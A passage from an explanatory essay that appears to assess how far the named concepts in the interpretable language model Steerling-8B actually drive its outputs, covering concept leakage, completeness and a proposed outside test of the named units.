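A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* compares the design to a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output, with an added loss that aligns some features with labels. The post raises the related objection that training a model to look interpretable could leave it with labelled concepts that have no causal effect on its decisions, but it doesn't test the model. The linear path partly answers this objection, because changing a concept's contribution necessarily changes the token scores. However, the linear path doesn't ensure that the activation follows the concept it is named after.

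Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* criticizes naming features after training, arguing that activations can be split along infinitely many directions and that nothing marks one split as correct. Labels narrow the choice for the supervised concepts, but the 100,000 discovered concepts have no labels, so a designer should check their names much as she would check the names of a sparse autoencoder's features.

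The remainder can substantially affect performance. In the language model from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, deleting the residual channel lowered the HellaSwag score from about 0.36 to 0.31. HellaSwag offers four possible endings for each passage, so guessing scores 0.25. Without the channel, the model kept about 0.06 of its 0.11 gain over guessing, a completeness of roughly 0.55. If the remaining concepts included discovered ones, the completeness of the named vocabulary alone could be lower.

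An outside test of the named units could start with a few dozen supervised concepts. People would label texts for each concept, and the tester would check whether a unit's value still predicts the next token among texts with the same label and similar preceding words. The tester would also replace each activation with one fixed value if the concept is present and another if it is absent, to see whether the model's output depends on the variation within each label. Steering experiments can't replace this test, since a unit may push text toward its named concept and also carry other information.

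It is still unknown how leakage behaves at the scale of Steerling-8B. The largest vocabulary on which Parisini and colleagues measured it has 112 bird concepts, for a task with 200 possible answers, and Steerling-8B has nearly 300 times as many supervised concepts. Sun and colleagues tested steerability at 8 billion parameters and found evidence that unnamed neurons can carry named concepts, but they didn't measure how much unnamed information the named units carry.
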